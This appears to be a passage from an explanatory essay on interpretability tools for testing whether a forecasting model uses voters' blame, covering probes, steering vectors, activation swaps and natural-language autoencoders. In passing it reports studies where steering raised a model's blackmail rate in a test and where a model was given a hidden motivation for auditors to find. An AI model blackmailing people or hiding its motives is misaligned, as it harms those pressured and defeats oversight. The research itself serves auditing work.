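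None of these probes tests for motives. A tester could train a new one on descriptions of voters, labelled by whom the voters blame, and it would probably work, because a network that predicts text must track the text's content. But information that a probe can read from a network needn't affect the network's answers. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, warns that probes often find features that play no causal role in the model. System A in the survey example predicted 40 votes whatever voters believed. A probe might still find information about blame in its activations, even though that information had no effect on the prediction.

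### Changing blame inside a network

A researcher can test whether a network uses such information by changing it inside the network and checking whether the answers change as they should. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as one of the most direct ways to distinguish a feature that merely accompanies a behaviour from one that causes it.

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, carried out this test for blame. They started with psychological theories in which blame depends on five factors:

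- Intention: the person acted deliberately.
- Voluntariness: nobody forced or pressured the person.
- Foreknowledge: the person knew, or should have known, what would happen.
- Controllability: the person could have prevented the outcome.
- Obligation: the person had a duty to prevent it.

The researchers wrote stories that varied these factors and added others based on posts by Reddit users. In one story, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning one of them. A platoon leader who knows about the workers chooses that building. The questions ask how responsible each person is and how much blame each deserves, with four possible answers from "no" to "high". Two psychologists answered separately, and the researchers kept the 7,639 questions on which the psychologists agreed. The best of 32 language models, Grok-4.3, gave the psychologists'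 answer 58% of the time, so even the best model was far from a reliable guide to how people assign blame.

The researchers then trained probes for the five factors in five small open models with between one and eight billion parameters. Intention and obligation were the easiest to read, with accuracy close to 90% in the three larger models, where guessing would give 50%. The weights of a probe also define a direction in which to change the activations:

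new activations = old activations + η × α × v

The direction v raises the probe's estimate of one factor, after the researchers have removed its overlap with the other four. α sets the strength of the change, and η is +1 to increase the factor or −1 to decrease it. In these stories, where something bad has always happened, increasing obligation should turn a "medium" judgement into "high", and decreasing it should produce "low" or "no".

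The changed model passed a test if its judgement moved as the theory predicts in significantly more than half of the stories. This had to hold relative to each of three comparisons: the unchanged model, the model changed in a random direction, and the model changed in a direction from a probe trained on scrambled labels. Five factors, five models and two kinds of judgement gave 50 tests at each depth in the network.

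| Where the researchers changed the activations | Tests passed, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 20% of the way through the layers | 6 |
| 60% of the way through | 33 |
| Final layer | 9 |

Intention and obligation passed in all five models, for both responsibility and blame, at 60% and 80% of the way through. Controllability passed least often.

The result is good evidence that something in these networks influences their judgements much as intention and obligation influence people's, but weaker evidence that the networks reason from obligation to blame. In the main test, the researchers changed the activations just before the model gave its answer. People with an obligation usually deserve more blame in these stories, so by that point the direction for "obligation" might partly be a direction for the answer "high". Comparisons with random directions wouldn't detect this. The models were giving their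 own verdicts, and a model could judge blame sensibly without being able to predict whom voters will blame.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, an earlier study by Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), examined a task closer to predicting other people. It used 6,800 descriptions of events from people who had also reported how they felt. In layer 9 of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, strengthening the representation of somebody else being responsible for the event made the model answer "anger" more often, and weakening it made the model answer "guilt" more often. The same changes gave psychologically implausible results in early layers and had no effect in late ones.

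Tak and colleagues studied how the model succeeds, using only descriptions for which it had named the right emotion, so their results don't show how often it succeeds. They also caution that the representation of responsibility may be correlated with the emotion without causing it.

Researchers have also intervened on how models handle beliefs. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system that searches for mechanisms inside other models. It found attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between words, that seemed to handle different kinds of belief. Strengthening or weakening these heads to suit the question produced net gains of 15.3% in a model with 410 million parameters, 8.8% at 1 billion and 3.5% at 2.8 billion. Adding hints to the prompt produced gains of only 1.6%, 3.1% and 0.1%. The gain from changing the heads fell as the models got larger, so it may be small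 in a model good enough to forecast politics.

### Swapping blame in the invented system

Another type of intervention copies activations from a model's run on one text into its run on another. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) used it to study how a model tracks what the characters in a story believe. The researchers proposed a series of steps that the model might follow. They then ran the model on two related stories, replaced some of its activations for the first story with those from the second, and checked whether the answer changed as the proposed steps implied. The share of swaps that change the answer in the implied way is called interchange intervention accuracy.

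A tester could apply this method to System C from the survey example, which predicted how many of 100 voters would support the government. The tester gives System C the unchanged text in which voters blame the fuel tax, but replaces the activations thought to represent blame with those from the text in which voters blame the storm. If the swap changes what System C represents the voters as blaming, its forecasts should match those it gave for the storm text.

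| Voter | Forecast before the swap | After the swap, if it changes blame | After the swap, if it changes only how popular the government seems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, whose income fell | 30 | 44 | 40 |
| Ben, whose income kept pace | 41 | 47 | 51 |

The average rise is ten votes in both of the last two columns. A swap that really changes blame should help the government more with Ana than with Ben, because in System C's forecasts blame matters most to people who have lost income. A rise of ten votes with both Ana and Ben would suggest that the tester has found something more general, such as how good or bad the news is for the government.

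The tester should swap only a small part of the system's activations, since replacing all of them would have the same effect as giving the system the other text. The replacements should come from texts on a different subject, such as hospital patients who blame a flu epidemic for long waits. If the forecasts still change as predicted, the activations represent something broader than the word "storm". After the swap, the system should still answer that prices rose by 6%.

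Changing how a language model represents an emotion can also alter the model's own behaviour. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) cites work by Anthropic in which strengthening a representation of desperation raised a model's rate of blackmail in a test from 22% to 72%. If a tester strengthens "anger" and the system predicts fewer votes for the government, the system may be representing angrier voters, or its own writing may have become more hostile. Asking it to forecast something that voters' anger shouldn't affect, such as next month's rainfall, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

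A failed intervention is hard to interpret. Adding a direction to a network's activations assumes that the network represents the concept as a single direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) discusses why this can fail. The concept may be entangled with others, have different directions in different contexts, or not correspond to a direction at all. A tester could therefore fail to find where a system represents voters' blame even if the system uses it in every forecast.

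Even a successful swap does not show that the system is right about people, because a system that wrongly assumes voters reward a government for taxes they blame on it could also pass. Comparing its forecasts with real voters' answers would expose the mistake.

### The state of the tools in late 2026

Better access to a network's internal activity is becoming more important because written reasoning may become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A future forecasting system might give a short explanation, or none, for a prediction that took a lot of computation.

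According to Lindsey's post, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how neural networks work internally, has also changed direction. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of a model's mechanisms, but this has proved difficult, so it now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has been more promising. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains.

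Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one way to translate a model's activations into text. Anthropic trains one copy of the model to turn activations into a written explanation and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. An explanation scores higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original. In one test, researchers gave a model a hidden motivation that caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor with this tool identified the motivation only 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without it.

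The explanations can also be wrong. Some include details that aren't in the original text. A reader can easily check these, but made-up details about the model's reasoning are much harder to verify. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. If voters who blame the government kept appearing in translations of the invented system's activity, that wouldn't settle the matter, but it would give the tester a good reason to try the blame swap.

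Some researchers are more optimistic about full explanations. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, has done preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, which suggest that about 90% of the units he examined have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses the work in *I Can See Everything*, considers it an important advance but argues that some of the reaction was exaggerated. Even if a tester knew that one unit responds to taxes and another to anger, they would still have to work out how the network combines thousands of such units into a forecast.

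These methods also require access to the system's weights, which the developers of the leading commercial models don't publish, so outsiders can usually only change the input text and see how the forecasts change. Testers have even fewer options with a numerical model trained from scratch, because it writes no reasoning and a copy of it can't turn activations into sentences. A tester with the weights could still probe it and change its activations, but would first need to know in which months in the data voters blamed the government.
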